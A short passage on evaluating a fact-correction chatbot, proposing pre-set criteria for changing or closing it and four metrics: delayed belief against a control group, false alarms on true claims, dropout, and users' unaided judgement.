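Mündges criticises Meta for not saying what result would make it keep professional fact-checkers. A correction service should decide before launch what results would lead it to change or close the chatbot, and then track four things:

- Delayed belief against a control group. Ask volunteers to rate several claims, correct a randomly chosen half of them straight away, and correct the others after a follow-up one or two months later. Use only claims for which a delay is harmless.
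- False alarms on true claims. Regularly ask the chatbot about several hundred true claims in each language it serves. If it rejects none of 300, its real false-alarm rate is probably below 1% for claims of that kind.
- Dropout. Count the people who open the chat but leave before getting an answer, as well as those who miss the follow-up, and include both when estimating the average effect.
- Unaided judgement. A few weeks later, ask users and the control group to rate new claims, both true and false, without the chatbot.
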